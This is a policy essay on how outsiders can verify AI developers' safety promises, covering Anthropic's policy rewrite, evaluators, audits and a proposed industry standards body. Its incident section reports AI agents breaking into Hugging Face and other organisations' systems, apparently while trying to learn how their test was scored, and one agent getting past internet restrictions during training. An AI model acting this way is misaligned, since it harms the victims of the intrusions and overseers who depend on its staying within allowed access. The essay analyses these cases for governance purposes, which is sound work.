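A company may score zero for security only because it keeps its defences secret, which can be sensible, so that zero is weak evidence of a broken promise. Eight companies scored zero for offering money to people who find flaws. That is fairly strong evidence, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Both zeros count the same in the total.

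Scores like these can also rank companies in the wrong order. A company that does 24 of the 30 things but publishes evidence of only 15 scores 50%, while one that does 18 and documents them all scores 60%. Companies can also get credit for things they didn't do, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and left out leaks and press reports. A company that described an excellent testing programme and then skipped it before a launch would still have received the point.

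Checks of the 2024 Seoul commitments have the same weakness. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a safety framework. METR counted twelve companies that had, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gave the same number in March 2026.

The more important Seoul promise was to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limit. Outsiders can hardly check this without seeing internal test results, and some companies have since changed their limits. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligent AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

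The reviewers were working on the institute's AI Safety Index, which relies more on judgement than counting. They grade companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, they use both public data and material the companies supply. Of the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic did best with a C+ (2.66 points), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

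A panel can notice things that a checklist would miss. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. But the grades depend on what the reviewers think a company ought to do, so they do not measure whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little could fail even if it kept every promise, and xAI got an F although it has published a framework.

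A company can rank first without the institute considering it safe. In November the institute condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

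### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The best-documented case of an AI company changing a promise is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to the third-level safeguards it already had, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if competitors did not match them, and now starts from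 weaker ones that it will add to if competitors add to theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

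Anthropic's second reason is political. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the US government had moved towards promoting AI instead. The third reason is that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes its top level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

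Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument against the old design, but it is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it implies that outsiders should have been less confident in the company's earlier findings that its models had not crossed a threshold.

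### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always allowed for competitors who did not make similar commitments. The first version made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so a careful reader in 2025 would have known that the pledge was conditional.

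Many people understood it differently, and some say that Anthropic's employees encouraged them to. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, staff described the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic went back on commitments. In a second post, he argues that many people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action, since the company can change it at any time.

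Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause while others moved ahead, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. They also value what the company added, especially the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally.

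They are probably right that an honest weak promise is better than a strong one nobody means to keep. But the honesty came late, after Anthropic had benefited for more than two years from people reading its pledge as the stronger promise, including when it recruited staff. Someone who took a job there in 2024 because of the pledge cannot go back and make that decision again.

The timing of the changes gives critics a more specific objection. According to Anthropic's record of the policy's versions, the company concluded on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said this ability was becoming harder to rule out. The policy required Anthropic to explain, for any model that crossed this threshold, how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and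 kept only a higher one.

Similarly, Anthropic revised its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May. Two weeks later, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the threshold.

Both could have an innocent explanation. A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, so honest corrections will tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. On the day it announced its conclusion, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that included some of what it would have had to explain. Outsiders could more easily tell honest corrections from convenient ones if the company tested each new model against both the old and new thresholds and published both results.

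### What a rewritable promise is worth

Suppose a company would lose 8 units of value in sales if it kept a pledge to pause. It would lose 10 in trust if it broke the pledge openly, but only 3 if it rewrote the pledge beforehand and explained why, so it will rewrite the pledge. The pledge appears to bind the company to any pause that would lose it less than 10, but the real limit is 3. Outsiders should therefore judge a pledge by how much the company would lose by taking the least damaging way out.

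Laws can make it harder for companies to avoid a commitment by changing it, though so far only slightly. California's SB 53 lets a large developer materially change its safety framework, but requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework may apply to the compliance document and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

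Anthropic has since given a little control to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, lets the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the policy is still changing quickly. It went through four versions in its first two and a half years and another five between February and July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect.

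The safety goals in Anthropic's new roadmap are weaker than its old commitments, because the company describes them as public but not binding and grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met one of them nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. This can be tested against a comparison group, and an outsider could in principle repeat the test. Within six weeks of version 3.0, Anthropic also declared that it had achieved its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which a company can do without finding anything out.

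The pledge to pause has partly returned in a looser form. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He set no threshold for that judgment and named nobody outside the company to make it. Anthropic did delay its next training run that month, although its policy did not require it to.

### When agents broke into other people's systems

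The break-ins of 2026 were a harder test of the companies' openness, because the companies had to tell people about failures they might otherwise never have discovered.

| Incident | When it happened | Who reported it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
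| An OpenAI model enters an Australian health portal | June | OpenAI, in September |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions during training | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

According to OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026, the victim in the first case went public before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI then let METR investigate. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored. Readers would have had less reason to believe the same findings from OpenAI itself.

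Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Anadolu Agency reported that the three breaches happened during badly configured evaluations, some more than three months earlier. Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins too. This looks like one of Sunstein's bandwagons, in which the first admission makes the next less embarrassing. The timing also suggests that several companies had not looked for such incidents or had not thought they needed to report them.

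### The late notice to Australia

Was OpenAI's September email to the Australian government late by any standard that the company had agreed to?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. But the law defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so a model reaching private files without hurting anyone would probably not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency services office, which has no duty to Australians. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours but does not take effect until January 2027. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies promised to share information about risks with governments but set no deadline. Australia's own reporting rule is still only planned.

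OpenAI does not seem to have violated any shared rule on how soon to tell a foreign government about an intrusion by its model. The Australian government could call the notice inadequate, but it could not point to a standard that OpenAI had agreed to and failed to meet. If a 15-day limit had applied and OpenAI had found the intrusion by the end of June, the notice would have been at least six weeks late.

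Outsiders should think less of a company's competence if poor monitoring kept it from finding the intrusion until September, but they should doubt its intentions if it knew in June and kept quiet. They can't tell which happened from the dates of the intrusion and the email, so a useful reporting rule would also require the developer to give the date of discovery and let someone check it against the company's logs.

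The case also shows how little a disclosure score can predict. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study and was one of the two companies that received a point for sharing information with government. It earned that point through an agreement with the American AI safety institute, but that agreement did not help Australia.

OpenAI reported the September incident within five days. It may have learned from the earlier criticism, or known that regulators and journalists were now watching. American agencies issued their voluntary practices in October, too late to apply to any of these cases.

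### What each kind of check can establish

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. "We ran this test on this model before release" is one example, whereas "we take safety seriously" is too vague to check. They recommended outside audits, organised attempts to make systems misbehave, rewards for finding flaws and shared records of incidents. They also discussed technical aids, such as logs that an auditor can follow and reliable measurement of the computing power a project uses.

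Developers now do most of these things in some form, which makes it easier to see where each one stops.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company claims, in words critics can quote later | Whether the claims are true or complete |
| Third-party tests | How the model the tester received behaved on those tests | How other models behave, including internal ones |
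| Audits | Whether records and practice match a written requirement | Whether the requirement is strict enough |
| Embedded evaluators | How the company reaches decisions and what its internal models do | Anything outside the access it agreed to give |
| Whistleblower protection | Facts that managers would prefer to hide, including their motives | Problems that no employee noticed or dared to report |
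| Incident reporting | Failures that someone detected | Undetected failures, and those outside the definition |

The methods work better together. A whistleblower can tell an auditor which records to ask for, and a tester can try to reproduce a reported incident. Anthropic's policy combines several methods. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. That check can confirm that a risk report appeared on time, but it doesn't have to cover whether the report's conclusion was right.

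Self-reporting can also be informative if a company admits something that outsiders would not have found. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were minor failings, and one of Anthropic's remedies was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Still, when a company admits to a short delay, readers have some reason to think it would disclose a much longer one.

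Incident counts can mislead for a related reason. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that does not, so it can easily look more dangerous.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give evaluators the same access employees have, but their companies have since done so in rather different ways.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, Anthropic will let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

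Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published.

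METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), is in the lowest tier. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic might have withheld permission for an unfavourable one.

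OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

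Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give them access like an employee's, because each evaluator gets only the access its project needs. He accepts that the arrangement may satisfy the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would tell readers that information is missing, but not whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding a scandal.

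Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He seems right if the aim is to check everything. A small team can still do useful work on a narrow question, such as whether the company ran the tests described in its last risk report, and its presence may discourage managers from writing things they would not want the team to read.

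### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But regulators assign those inspectors, and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement.

By Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free computing credits. But it still depends on them for access, which evaluators of frontier models need as much as money. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, seems to fit the criteria less well, since it formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services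 built on Claude. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer to discuss a sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests some independence but also shows how close such relationships can become.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and checked by others who repeated some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories then polluted less.

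State legislators have begun to take some of these decisions away from developers. Illinois has passed an audit law, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. A legal duty stops a developer from refusing an audit when it expects a bad result, which is when outsiders most need one. A registry can limit the choice to qualified auditors, and it discourages leniency if the state can remove auditors for it. Neither measure removes the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

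Legislators could copy the Gujarat design fairly directly, by charging every frontier developer a fee, paying auditors from the pooled money and having a regulator assign them at random. Random assignment would make little difference at first, because only a handful of organisations are qualified and some already work for several developers. The repeat measurements would be even harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney, but two competent teams testing the same AI model may disagree because they used different methods. Until testers agree on methods, a regulator will struggle to tell a lenient auditor from one who chose a different but reasonable method.

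## Would an industry standards body make AI developers more credible?

AI auditors could be chosen, and their testing methods decided, by a regulator or by a self-regulatory organisation that companies set up. An industry pays this kind of organisation to write rules for its members and check that they follow them. AI developers have had a joint organisation since 2023, but its role does not include checking on its members.

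### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members must develop frontier models, show a commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's joint work. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, but this is true only if Chinese developers are excluded.

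The Frontier Model Forum works on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, AI security, and safety frameworks. It publishes issue briefs and technical reports, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Its founders started a fund for independent safety research with more than $10 million in initial commitments, according to PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*.

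Some of this is useful without any enforcement. A developer that finds a new way around its model's safeguards can warn the others, who benefit even if nobody checks what they do with the warning. But the Forum cannot make a member follow its guidance, submit a model for testing or delay a launch, and it cannot fine a company that breaks its own safety policy. A careless company with enough staff to take part could remain a member for years, so membership gives outsiders little reason to believe what a company says.

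### From a public body to a private one

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. TechCentral connects the industry's interest to the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 about a month earlier. The shutdown showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, and companies wanted a more orderly process.

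Under Hassabis's proposal, the US government would back the standards body and the industry would provide most of the money. The body's staff would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The same rule would apply to foreign and open-weight models, but start-ups and universities would be exempt.

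Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset" because it would show that a lab matters. That could help attract members, but the prestige would come from having a powerful model, which isn't evidence that the model is safe.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day. Amodei agreed with the aim but preferred a federal agency with the power to block models. On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA.

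Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's plan for a standards body has no public supervisor, but the companies did not simply set out to avoid one. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the negotiations, the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. Work on it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

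The three were already in talks before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that they hoped to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would:

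- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certify auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models for the US government, but industry insiders doubt that it has enough expertise and money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The group's possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden.

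In early December 2026 the authority still appeared to be only a plan. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but neither the companies nor established news outlets seem to have confirmed this. The plan is not yet behind schedule, because its timetable runs into 2027, but Hassabis had wanted a body operating before the end of 2026. Companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. All three founders signed the accord, so they will probably choose their auditors before the authority can certify any.

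### How the plan compares with FINRA

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes rules for stockbrokers, examines their firms and punishes those that break the rules. It is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law. Congress allowed such bodies in 1938, and for decades brokers could choose not to join, though members could deny non-members the discounts they gave one another. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

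| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Reported plan for the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal securities law | Government backing, with legal force later | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |
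| Public supervisor | The SEC | Government backing and board seats | None |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Mostly industry | Not reported, but presumably industry |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority | Not reported |

Since brokers have to join FINRA, customers learn little from membership itself, but they can check a broker's disciplinary record in FINRA's free public database. A broker with twenty clean years can point to examinations that a dishonest one might well have failed. FINRA's penalties also matter more because brokers cannot easily escape them. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, and a firm that refuses to pay can lose the right to do business.

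Brokers fund FINRA, the body that regulates them, but their leverage over it is limited because they have to pay their fees whether or not they like its decisions. FINRA can also afford to lose one of its more than 3,000 member firms. A voluntary body funded equally by three AI developers would lose a third of its budget if one resigned.

Even with these features, FINRA can miss a great deal. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. He ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said was outside its authority, but a committee of its board concluded in 2009 that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

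Like FINRA, the proposed authority would be funded by industry, but so far it has none of the powers that make up for this in FINRA's case. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out how it would enforce its standards. It might be able to enforce them without a statute if hospitals, banks and government agencies bought only from members in good standing, much as some manufacturers buy only from suppliers with an ISO 14001 certificate. A developer would then lose sales if it were expelled. But buyers would need to learn about bad results, so the authority would have to publish at least some of them.

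### The cartel charge

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, for instance by restricting what they sell. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but argues that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

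Cohere competes with these companies for business customers, so Gomez has a commercial reason to object. But he says he is not against shared standards as such, and Cohere's later signing of the Paris Call, in November, supports that. The Paris Call had government backing and remained open to new signatories, as BetaKit noted, whereas three leading developers were planning the authority among themselves.

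The founders could answer much of this criticism by publishing draft standards, giving smaller developers votes and letting people outside the industry choose most of the board. Hassabis's proposal included seats for open-source developers, but nobody has reported whether the current plan does. Whether the word "cartel" fits also depends on what the members agree to do. They could still compete if they shared a test for biological-weapons risk, but not if they agreed on a common release date.

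### Members grading themselves

Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. An industry standards body may go easy on its member companies if they appoint its leaders. An independent majority on the board helps only if the companies cannot remove directors whose conclusions would cost them money.

Independent experts are hard to find in such a small field. The possible scientific advisers 李 names include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both know the subject very well. But the authority would certify auditors, and METR already evaluates OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes could be advising on rules for her own organisation. She could stay out of those decisions, but if everyone with a similar connection did the same, few experts might be left to make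 them.

### Would it displace public regulation?

Legislators might treat a private body as a reason to wait. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations without solving the problem.

The authority has displaced little in Washington so far, because the federal version had already stalled. It could displace more in California. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the authority's members later lobby against these proposals by arguing that they already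 regulate themselves, this objection will look much stronger.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. It is reasonable to worry about an agency whose leaders depend on one politician's favour, but that does not mean the companies should create the independent body themselves. A state could require developers to hold a certificate from a private body that the state supervises, much as the SEC supervises FINRA.

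Competition between private bodies could also weaken assessments, because if customers and regulators accept a certificate from any of them, a developer that expects to fail one assessment can look for an easier one. Two current efforts could lead to such competition. In June, OpenAI supported the Appia Foundation in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The foundation is to write specifications that third parties can use to check whether AI systems meet existing standards. California is also creating a framework for independent verification organisations.

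### Small and open-weight developers

The working group expects to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments, according to 李, though the standards could cover their models if those became capable enough. Being left out spares small companies some costs but gives them less influence over rules that may later apply to them, including the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models.

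The exemption also reduces safety, because testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which a company cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Meta may not want to join anyway. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

Companies on a standards committee can also use it to harm their rivals directly. In the 1970s, an executive of a company that made safety devices for boilers helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and others arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. An AI standards body would face the same danger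 if one developer's engineers could rule on another's model.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by their effects on competition. The government can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who can win three times their losses.

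A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the society was in effect arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. If AI developers agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, their defence would be similar.

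The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the legal risk of some joint research, would give such an agreement only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a useful distinction between sharing technical information and coordinating business decisions. Applied to the kinds of cooperation that developers have discussed, it gives roughly this picture:

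| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports, vulnerabilities and defences | Low | The information is technical and helps everyone protect their systems |
| Joint safety testing | Fairly low | It can improve safety if members keep their business plans to themselves |
| Common standards and certified auditors | Depends on the design | They can affect product design or shut out competitors |
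| Discussing training budgets or release dates | High | Rivals could use the information to compete less |
| Agreeing to delay development or release | Highest | It directly limits what customers can buy |

In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million over exhaust emissions, a case Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The two companies and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the scheme. A shared AI standard is therefore legally safer, as well as more useful, if every member remains free to exceed it.

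### What American officials have said

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for one in its talks with Anthropic and Google. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He compared this to "moat-digging" and said he was giving his personal opinion.

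Other officials doubted that companies needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division before him, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

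The officials are probably right about sharing incident reports, but the 2014 statement barely addresses agreements on when to release a product. A developer can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched its programme for these requests in July 2026, then a month later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The department's assurances also do not stop private lawsuits.

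Four subscribers have already filed such a suit, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's September essay. The subscribers want to represent paying customers across the country, who they say will get less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for rules. Public praise for an essay is much less specific than a contract to delay a product, so they may struggle to prove an agreement. A written schedule from a standards body would make an agreement much easier to prove.

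The law also makes it harder for a private body to acquire the powers that would make it credible. If customers bought only from members, an expelled developer could sue its competitors for organising a boycott. FINRA has much more protection because Congress established its role and the SEC supervises it. Even so, in 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Without a similar law, the founders of an AI body may have to choose between weak penalties and a serious risk of being sued.

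### How a careless developer would fare

If a developer only has to pay a fee and sign a statement to join the Standards Authority, it will join for the reputation even if it does not want to spend more on safety. A better entry requirement would be to let an outside team check whether the company has kept the promises in its existing safety framework. The three founders should have to pass the same check, since otherwise the authority would begin with members that nobody had examined.

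Careless developers must also face a cost while they remain members. Suppose membership brings a developer $100 million a year in extra profit, and the authority tells it to hold back a model for two months, which would cost it $150 million. The developer would resign and release the model. The authority's leaders can foresee this, so they have reason to avoid any ruling that costs a member more than $100 million. If the law required membership to sell in the United States, and those sales brought in $5 billion a year in profit, the developer would accept the delay.

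A company could also try to avoid detection by controlling what inspectors see. Hassabis's proposal would have companies submit models shortly before release, but Holland & Knight reports that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were running an internal OpenAI research model. A pre-release test might never have covered that model, much as Madoff's examiners looked at the wrong part of his business. The authority would need access to models during training and a list of every highly capable model its members run, and employees would need to be able to report any missing from the list.

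The authority could assign and pay the auditors itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that a careless member couldn't choose a lenient one. Someone would then need to check the authority's own work, because a long run of clean reports could mean that its members were careful or that its auditors were missing problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that developers neither choose nor pay, could repeat a random sample of the tests and publish how often its results differed from the auditors'. This would make it harder for a careless developer to go undetected.
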